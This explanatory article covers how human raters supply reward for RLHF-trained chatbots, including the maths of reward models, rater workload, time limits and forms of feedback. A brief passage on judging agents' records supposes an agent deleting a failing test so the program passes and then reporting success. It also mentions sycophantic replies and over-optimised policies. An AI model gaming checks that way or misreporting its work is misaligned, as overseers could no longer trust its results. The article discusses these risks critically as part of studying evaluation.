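# Human raters as the source of reward in training chatbots: what judging demands and where it goes wrong

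## How does a person's judgement become a reward for a chatbot?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's opinions of its answers. Developers pay people to read competing answers and pick the better one. They then train a second model to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with that model. By 2023 this had become the main way of turning a raw language model into a product. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained this way.

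Raters, also called annotators, labellers or contractors in the literature, are people who judge a model's answers so that developers can use the judgements for training or evaluation. A rater's judgement reaches the chatbot indirectly, as a number that another model predicts.

### Why no program can supply the reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number (the reward) and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A program can sometimes compute the reward without human judgement, as when a video game keeps score or a short script compares the answer to a sum with the known solution. Most dialogue has no known solution to compare a reply with. If a user asks how to tell a landlord that the rent will be late, dozens of quite different replies would work, and a fluent, courteous one may still get tenancy law wrong. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues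 (2022) start from this problem in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. They write that in many settings "there is no program that computes the system's objective".

Automatic measures exist for some language tasks, but they are crude. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues chose summarisation as the test case for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) partly because critics had found that such measures track human opinion poorly.

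Another route, which developers often take first, is imitation, in which people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. But Stiennon's team had already pointed out that imitation doesn't distinguish between an error that matters, such as an invented fact, and one that doesn't, such as a slightly different synonym. People can also recognise good work that they could not produce themselves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expect human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and conversation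 fits that description well.

Raters don't hand out the reward directly because reinforcement learning needs far too many trials. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million generated texts in each training run, but their models for writing in a given style needed only 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 texts. A model that predicts the raters' judgements scores the rest. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also explains that such a model is used because human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent.

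### Collecting the choices

Researchers call the chatbot being trained the policy, a term for any rule that selects the next action, which for a chatbot is the next word. The cycle starts with prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website, while Anthropic's came from live conversations in which raters chose any text-based task they liked. The policy then writes several answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.

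The basic unit is the pairwise preference, one rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Bai and colleagues showed raters two replies at each turn of a conversation, and the rater continued from the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a rater who has read the prompt once produces many comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together and treated them as separate evidence, the reward model fitted the quirks of its data after a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a group.

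### Turning choices into scores

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Raters never supply a correct score for it to copy, only choices, so something has to connect the two. That link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

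Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, r(A) − r(B). It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's.

If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option the rater rejected. A vote for B therefore pushes the two scores together about 2.7 times as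 hard as a vote for A pushes them apart. If 73 raters in 100 pick A and 27 pick B, these pushes cancel out and the scores stay where they are.

Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the higher-scoring response the same 73% chance of being preferred as any other pair one point apart. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention; Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of their human-written demonstrations to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this system to Elo ratings in chess. By the conversion that Bai and colleagues give, one point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Scores predict which response a rater would prefer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading them as absolute measures of quality.

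Developers can test the predictions on choices they held back from training. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by score difference and checked whether raters had preferred the higher-scoring answer as often as the formula predicted. The predicted and actual rates matched very closely for a reward model fitted only to judgements of helpfulness. For a model fitted to judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, raters preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than predicted.

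### Training the policy, and holding it back

Once the reward model is trained, the rest of the training can run without people. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the early projects used proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each update small.

Left alone, this process wanders off. The reward model has seen only the sort of text that the earlier policy wrote, and its scores for anything stranger are guesses. Developers therefore subtract a drift penalty:

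total reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_now / p_start)

Here p_now is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that model. The average of the logarithm of p_now/p_start over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If an answer scores 2.0 and the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the reward is 1.7.

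Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The strength of the penalty depends on β. The policy that would maximise the total reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. Ziegler's team state this result and use it as a point of comparison. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises 2.7-fold when β is 1 and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.1. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001. At the distances they usually saw between the policy and its starting point, the penalty lowered the reward by less than a tenth of a point, and they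 thought it might be unnecessary. They relied more on collecting fresh judgements, the last step of the cycle.

Raters need to compare new answers as training proceeds, because training moves the policy away from the answers they have seen. In one set of video-game tests by Christiano and colleagues, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward stood in for the raters. When the researchers gathered all of its choices at the beginning, the system learning to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. For the Anthropic assistant, Bai and colleagues had raters compare answers from newly trained policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, refitting the reward model and training again each time. They also ran a controlled test with two datasets of equal size, one of about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest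 model and one that mixed in comparisons from later models. Raters clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture. Since everything else was equal, the gain came from including the later models' comparisons. Choosing how often to collect new comparisons takes judgement, because Casper and colleagues explain that doing so too often wastes labels, while doing so too rarely lets the policy drift to where the reward model is unreliable. Over-optimisation means pushing a policy so far that its score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

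### What the formula takes for granted

Using the Bradley–Terry formula means making two assumptions that are not quite true: that each answer has one score shared by everybody, and that when raters disagree they are making random errors around that score.

A single rater may prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is kinder. No three scores can represent this cycle, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the model. Differences between raters are a bigger problem. If half of a group always picks A and the other half always picks B, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if everyone had chosen at random. The same work cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the mix of rater types, and that raters must rank at least three answers for this to be possible.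 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses voting theory to explain that when raters differ, fitting one score implicitly applies a rule for combining their preferences, which nobody deliberately chose. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the policy on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

The formula also doesn't measure how strongly each rater prefers a reply. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer one reply after a typing error is corrected, and 95% prefer another after a dangerous drug dose is corrected. The formula assigns both corrections the same gain, about 2.9 points. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that scores derived in this way poorly predicted the strengths of preference that raters gave when asked directly. Real datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair of replies, so they don't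 even provide a frequency from which to estimate strength. Bai and colleagues did ask their raters how strong each preference was, but they dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

The formula can underestimate how often raters make honest mistakes. When two answers' scores differ by five points, it gives a rater a less than 1% chance of picking the worse one, but people misread and misclick even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps the assumed error rate at 5% or higher. The loss functions in the later papers on summaries and InstructGPT have no such allowance.

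The formula only has to be good enough, and it is when raters' errors are random, because those errors average out over enough comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test in which simulated noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. The trend under study kept its shape, with a slightly looser fit. But the noise in that test came from the Bradley–Terry model itself. Mistakes that most raters share do not average out, and neither do real differences of opinion.

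### Measuring agreement

Developers therefore want to know how often raters agree. Inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which different raters give the same judgement, and in the early projects it ran from 63% to 77%, by the count of Casper and colleagues. The raw percentage can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

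alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two raters check the same ten answers for threats, and each flags one answer, but a different one. They agree on eight answers out of ten, or 80%. Their 20 verdicts consist of two "threat" and 18 "fine", and two verdicts drawn at random from these would differ 19% of the time. The raters differed 20% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.19, or about −0.06, which means they agreed about threats no better than chance.

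Suppose the same two raters check ten other answers. Both flag the same four, both pass another four, and they split on the last two, with each rater flagging one. Raw agreement is again 80%. The 20 verdicts are now half flags and half passes, so two drawn at random differ 53% of the time, and alpha rises to 0.62.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to choose between pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. With 900 choices, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, training it to continue text in a "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive" style. Raters preferred its continuations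 to those of the version without this training in more than 85% of cases. The method worked less well for summaries, where models trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues tried summaries again in 2020 with larger models and closer supervision of raters. Raters preferred their smaller model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

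In 2022 researchers applied the method to general assistants. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, and raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers. Anthropic's assistant followed a month later. Bai and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness for it, and largely left raters to decide what the two words meant.

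### Human preferences in 2026

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF alongside two other kinds of reinforcement learning for language models. One uses rewards that a program can verify, mainly in mathematics and coding. The other uses rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that an AI judge, a language model standing in for the human rater, uses to score each answer. According to *C2* (2026), pairwise preferences are still the widely available training data for conventional reward models, partly because rubrics cost more to write. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much a leading laboratory relies on each source. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Opus 5, one of its 2026 models, to follow values set out in the company's written constitution, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that the company disclosed little else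 about how it built the model.

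## What does a rater have to do to judge one answer?

A rater has to read a conversation, work out what the user wanted from it, read two or more replies and decide which of their faults matter. A dataset of human preferences may record only which reply won.

In OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise possible replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) by Cox, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media. Cox saw the instruction guides, some of the users' prompts and the rating system. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

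### One task, step by step

The rater picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. After reading the prompt, the rater summarises what the user is asking for, then rates and criticises a set of replies. According to the guide, an excellent reply should "understand the user's intent, provide helpful and accurate assistance" and be clear, natural and appropriately warm.

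Each stage of judging involves several smaller tasks. Suppose a tenant asks for a message telling the landlord that the rent will be a week late, and adds that surely he can't charge a fee for that. The prompt contains two requests, one for a message and one for a legal answer. A rater who misses the second will prefer the answer with the nicer message. Summarizing the request in writing makes the rater settle on an interpretation before scoring, and lets someone else check it.

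The legal answer depends on where the tenant lives, which the prompt may not mention. Some Project Lily tasks include a "user memories summary", an outline of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which in some cases gives their location. The location may settle the legal point, but the summary is private and gives the rater more to read. The guide tells raters to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns, so they also have to decide whether they should be judging the task. OpenAI first filters personal details out of the conversations, but according to Cox, the company acknowledges that some get through.

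Now suppose that reply A offers a warm, three-sentence message and assures the tenant that landlords can never charge for late rent. Reply B's message is stiffer, but the reply explains that late fees depend on the tenancy agreement and local law. To choose between them properly, the rater has to look up the law. But in 2023 the guidelines for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, told raters they did not need to do a rigorous fact check, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

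If A is wrong, the rater must still decide how much the error matters, given that the tenant would rather send A's message. A also tells the tenant what they hoped to hear, a fault known as sycophancy. Project Lily's raters look for this and for replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person.

Even a simple request can call for several unrelated checks. A journalist who rates chatbots through Outlier, an online platform for such work, told Nieman Lab how she would judge a cover letter written from a job description. She would check that it included the experience the description specified, made grammatical sense and had the right tone. She can check the experience against the job description, but can judge the tone only by her own sense of what an employer expects.

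Finally, the rater has to justify the choice. Written reasons take time, but without them a careless choice looks the same as a careful one. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), a contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random. A critique that identifies the false sentence in reply A is harder to fake. On the OpenAI projects in that report, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors, a second group of contractors reviews the first group's work.

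Raters on these projects also have to do the reading and writing themselves. Mercor, one of the companies that supply them, forbids them by contract to use language models and removes anyone who breaks the rule. Reviewers may not even use Grammarly or AI translation. The ban is meant to stop raters from pasting the replies into a chatbot and submitting another model's opinion as their own.

### Four kinds of demand

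Judging an answer takes time, working memory, expertise and a tolerance for upsetting material. A task can require a lot of one and little of the others. Checking a long travel itinerary is slow but needs no special training. A doctor may need only a few seconds to judge a two-line answer about a drug dose, but people without medical training usually can't judge it at all. A rater may have trouble forgetting a short message from someone in despair, even if it takes little time to read.

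Time is the easiest to measure, because the software can log when a task opens and closes. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge answers to patients' questions and timed them from when each answer appeared until they moved on to the next. Such logs include any time the rater spent away from the desk. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared rubric scoring with choosing between answers, left 56 outliers, ranging from half an hour to about 54 hours, off its timing chart to keep it legible. A few values that large can greatly inflate the mean, so the median is a safer summary.

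Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind while using it. A rater reading the second reply has to remember the first, along with the user's request and the criteria. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested what people recalled after either a simple or a complex dialogue with a chatbot, and asked them how demanding the task felt. Mental demand differed more between the two groups than any other kind of workload in the questionnaire. But the correlation between recall and reported mental demand was only 0.13, so either one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation was also positive, meaning that people who remembered more tended to report slightly more demand. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much of it a rater has retained.

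Employers mostly assess expertise before the work starts, through credentials and qualification tests. Bologna and colleagues recruited physicians from a freelance website based on their credentials and recent jobs, then ran two pilot studies in which candidates had to explain any large disagreements with the others. During the main study, the physicians also rated their confidence in each evaluation on a five-point scale. These ratings help identify answers that raters found difficult, but they can miss mistakes that raters made confidently.

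Emotional strain is the hardest to measure, and researchers rely mainly on what raters report about themselves. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. These forms show that workers may see such material, but they don't measure how it affects them.

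### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The usual tool for measuring how heavy a task feels is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Its six questions, reproduced in *Connecting the Dots* (2026), cover how mentally demanding, physically demanding and hurried the task was, how successful the person was, how hard they had to work, and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt. The success question is easy to misread because its scale runs from perfect to failure, so a low number is good. *Connecting the Dots* added a note warning participants about this.

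In the simplest version, the raw TLX, the overall score is the average of the six answers. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), which tested a tool for programmers, reports the following means on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Question | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 29.55 |
| Physical demand | 20.45 |
| Time pressure | 17.27 |
| Performance | 15.91 |
| Effort | 23.64 |
| Frustration | 19.55 |
| Overall (average of the six) | 21.06 |

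The study treats this as a light workload, but its estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for mental demand runs from about 15 to 45.

The original procedure adds weights. The person looks at every pair of the six headings, 15 pairs in all, and chooses the one that contributed more to the workload. Each heading's weight is the number of times the person chose it. Suppose a rater gives scores of 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 70 for time pressure, 30 for performance, 60 for effort and 50 for frustration. The raw score is 300/6, or 50. If mental demand wins five of the comparisons, time pressure four, effort three, frustration two, performance one and physical demand none, the weighted score is

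(5 × 80 + 4 × 70 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 10) / 15 = 66

The raw score is lower because it gives physical demand a full sixth of the total, although it hardly matters in a desk job.

For raters, the scores on individual survey questions are more informative than the total. In a survey modelled on the NASA-TLX, Bologna and colleagues' physicians reported that judging an answer as a whole was less demanding, mentally and physically, than judging it sentence by sentence, but they felt less successful at it and more discouraged. Averaging the six scores would partly cancel out these differences. The questionnaire is of little use for measuring emotional strain, because its one question about feelings combines irritation with insecurity and stress. The score doesn't show whether a description of violence or a slow website upset the rater.

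### Working against a timer

Raters often can't choose how long to spend on a judgement. AWU-CWA, a trade union for workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025. Of these, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt that the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. The two organisations found respondents through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and some respondents moderated content or rated search results instead of chatbots.

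One contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day, with five minutes for each task. A former Outlier worker recalled projects with an average of five minutes per task, where some tasks required reading, grading and commenting on text as long as an essay. On other projects, the task expired when the time ran out, and a rater who hadn't finished wasn't paid for it.

A rater with five minutes to compare two 500-word answers has time for little more than reading them. At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, reading both once takes a little over four minutes. That leaves about 50 seconds to read the prompt, check the facts, choose an answer, and write down the reasons. A 15-minute limit leaves almost 11 minutes for these tasks, but if each answer makes ten claims worth checking and each check takes a minute, checking alone takes 20 minutes.

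The physicians' timings suggest that this allowance is not excessive. The answers they judged averaged about 133 tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 100 words. Reading that much takes about 25 seconds, but the physicians spent an average of 239 seconds on each answer when they judged it whole. They also had to read the patient's question and rate the answer for correctness, relevance and how well it communicated risks. If time grows in proportion to length, judging a 500-word answer with the same care would take about 20 minutes, and judging two would take about 40.

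A rater who is short of time will probably spend less of it checking facts, because tone and layout are visible on a first reading and facts require a search. Some raters escalate or skip the task instead. More than 60% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey did so at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. They presumably drop the long and difficult tasks, so developers may get the fewest judgements on the tasks where careful judgement would be most useful.

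Working too fast is also risky. Cox reports that reviewers on the OpenAI projects regard very quick completion as one sign that a contractor has used AI.

### Judging outside one's own field

More time doesn't help much if the rater can't follow the answer. Contractors who rated Google's Gemini for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic used to be told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that this had changed. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new instruction, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required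 a special consent form.

One contractor objected that raters had been allowed to skip tasks so that someone better qualified could take them. Google spokesperson Shira McNamara (named in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024) replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style and format. She added that their ratings don't directly affect Google's algorithms but together help measure how well its systems are working.

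Google has a point about style, since someone who can't follow a mathematical proof can still tell whether it is clearly laid out. But if that partial judgement goes into one overall score, good layout can make up for a false proof. The rater's note prevents this only if whoever uses the scores acts on it. Even if the ratings are used only to measure Gemini, as Google says, an inexpert judgement may still make a wrong answer look good in the results.

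The problem extends beyond Google. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and only 13% said this never happened.

Another solution is to hire people who know the subject. Mercor told Cox that it hires experts "for their expertise and judgement". *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work, had people from the relevant occupation rank the results without knowing who or what had produced them. Specialists cost more, though perhaps less than expected. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* earned $25 an hour, or about $1.66 for each answer judged as a whole.

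Expertise improves a rater's judgement only if the rater gets prompts that match it, and hiring specialists doesn't guarantee that. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then given them almost entirely the same work as colleagues without advanced degrees.

### Why long answers, code and agents' records cost more

In recent measurements, one judgement took anywhere from seconds to more than an hour. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds to read a caption and rate how well it described a picture. The physicians took four minutes to judge a short medical answer. For *GDPval*, experts took more than an hour for each comparison of finished professional work, and they wrote detailed justifications.

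Longer answers are harder to judge because they take more time to read and more working memory to check for contradictions. An answer that makes ten claims has 45 pairs of claims that might conflict, and one that makes 50 has 1,225. Nobody checks every pair, but a rater can notice a contradiction only if they still remember the earlier claim when they reach the later one.

Code takes a lot of effort to judge because a program can read well and still fail. The rater needs to run it and think of unusual inputs that might break it, such as an empty file or a date in the wrong format. If the code changes existing software, the rater also has to understand enough of that software to judge whether the change will break anything else.

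The record of an AI agent's actions is harder still to judge. An agent works by itself, opening files, running commands and searching the web, and may take hundreds of steps before it writes a final report, which may be short and pleasant to read. The rater has to find out whether the agent did what the report describes, and whether it did anything else along the way. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails one of its automatic tests, and it deletes the test. The program now passes all the remaining tests, so a rater who reads only the final report will reward the agent.

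Judging professional work takes an expert a long time, though it may be easier than producing it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses figures from *GDPval*, in which an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade the results. Using the grading time as an estimate of how long a review takes, it calculates that even an AI that produced drafts instantly could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast if an expert reviewed every draft. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when *GDPval* appeared, needed about four and a half minutes for a draft, so it could have written 24 more in the time an expert spent judging one piece of work.

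## Which form of feedback yields most for a rater's time?

A rater who has spent several minutes reading a prompt and its answers can report a verdict with one click or with a page of criticism. The form of the report determines how much of that reading is of any use in training. Take the tenant's request again, where reply A has the warmer message and a false claim about late fees, and reply B is stiffer but correct. Raters could respond in any of seven ways:

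| Form of feedback | What the rater has to hold in mind | What training receives | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One answer and a standard for "good enough" | One of two labels | How good or bad the answer is, and why |
| Numerical score | One answer and a steady idea of what each number means | A number | The reasons, and small differences within one score |
| Choice between two | Two answers | The winner | The size of the gap, and whether either answer is any good |
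| Ranking of several | All the answers and the order so far | An order, which splits into pairs | The sizes of the gaps, and whether the top answer is any good |
| Written critique | The answer and the reasons for its faults | Text | A number that the reward model can learn to predict |
| Edited answer | The whole answer, including every place where a fault recurs | A better answer and one before-and-after pair | The policy's own wording |
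| Correction at the first wrong word | The answer up to its first fault | The position of the fault, a replacement and several pairs | Faults with no single position, such as an omission or a cold tone |

Chatbots also ask ordinary users for thumbs up or down, but paid raters usually do something more demanding.

### Counting the information in a ranking

One way to compare these forms is to count the bits of information each can carry. A judgement with n equally likely outcomes carries log2(n) bits, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, as does a choice between two answers, and a score from 1 to 7 carries at most 2.8. Four answers can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so a ranking of four carries at most log2(24), or 4.6 bits. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits.

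Counting pairs exaggerates how much information the rater contributed, because the pairs in a ranking aren't independent. Once the rater has put A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. The 6 and 36 pairs in these rankings could carry 6 and 36 bits only if each pair were a separate choice. Mistakes also spread across pairs, so a rater who misreads one answer out of nine may get all eight of its pairs wrong.

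This overlap caused trouble for InstructGPT when the pairs were shuffled, because each answer in a ranking of nine could appear in eight separate updates. Ouyang and colleagues grouped the pairs by prompt and divided the loss by the number of pairs. Without that division, prompts with more answers would dominate the training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. The grouping also saves computing, because the reward model processes each answer once instead of once per pair. Equal weighting may give longer rankings too little weight, since a ranking of nine can carry four times as much information as a ranking of four.

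Ranking makes good use of reading time. A rater who reads four answers as two separate pairs provides at most half a bit of information per answer. Ranking the four together provides up to 1.15 bits per answer, and ranking nine provides up to about 2. But sorting four answers can take five comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19 or more, many of them involving answers the rater read some time ago. If a tired rater puts the bottom five of nine in a random order, the ranking still produces 36 pairs, but 10 of them are random.

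### Scoring against comparing

In theory, scores yield the most information, up to 2.8 bits per answer, and anyone can later convert two scores into a choice between the answers. Developers have still favoured comparisons, according to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), because they assume people find them easier.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who either gave numbers or picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices and counted errors. Direct choices had the lower error rate in every task, with 6% against 18% for the areas of circles and 17% against 46% for distances between cities. Advertising taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot, had no right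 answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead, and the gap was only 29% against 31%. People also finished sooner when comparing, though they presumably gave about half as many answers, since the questions came in pairs. Shah and colleagues advise trying both forms on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons if they are accurate enough to make up for providing only one bit each.

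In a more recent study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both score and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts agreed more closely on the ranking when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores, and comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements. However, comparisons didn't provide a dependable scale. Two methods of converting them into scores from 1 to 5 differed by an average of 0.28 points, or 0.16 when the researchers anchored both methods to paintings that the experts had given similar scores.

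### When scores and choices conflict

Scores and choices can also favour different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same 500 pairs of chatbot answers, and the two matched for only 41% of pairs. They favoured opposite answers in 14%, and in the remaining 45%, one form produced a tie and the other a winner.

Zhao and colleagues cite this as a case of raters contradicting themselves, but Bansal and colleagues had 13 people give the scores and 13 others make the choices. Some of the conflict is therefore ordinary disagreement between people. The match is still poor, because chance alone would produce agreement on 33% of pairs, given how often each verdict occurred. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports conflicts between scoring and comparison in AI judges too.

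The form of feedback used in testing also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with another model's, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5. When people gave scores instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on choices and 5 for the one trained on scores. Developers who use the same form of feedback for training and testing may therefore overestimate how well their method works.

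The best evidence from raters who gave both scores and preferences is in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The raters scored two answers from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90, so the raters' choices mostly matched their scores, perhaps because they had only just given them. But they still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, a difference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

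### Asking how strong the preference is

A rater who has already chosen the better answer can say how much better it is with very little extra work. Wang and colleagues offered six options, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and no tie. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs with known winners. Giving stronger preferences more weight raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Training on helpfulness scores alone gave 93.0%, and training on scores first and weighted choices afterwards gave 93.7%. These are small differences on one benchmark, but they suggest that scores and weighted choices complement each other.

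In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Raters reported that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time for each item. In a small experiment with 401 cases, training on these amounts favoured the rater's overall preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. If the result holds at a larger scale, asking for amounts would improve training a lot for little extra rater time.

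Strong preferences also seem more stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of cases where they had first called it "much better", and in 59% where they had called it "slightly better". There were only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be partly luck.

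### Critiques, edits and corrections

Written criticism takes longer, and its main use is to train models that write. The *HelpSteer3* (2025) project gathered critiques from three to five raters per task and passed them to separate raters, who edited the answers. The researchers then trained one model to criticise answers and another to revise them. Critiques worked less well as a source of reward. Wang and colleagues' model scored 88.1% on RewardBench when trained to write out the raters' justifications before naming the better answer, and 90.0% when trained only to name the better answer.

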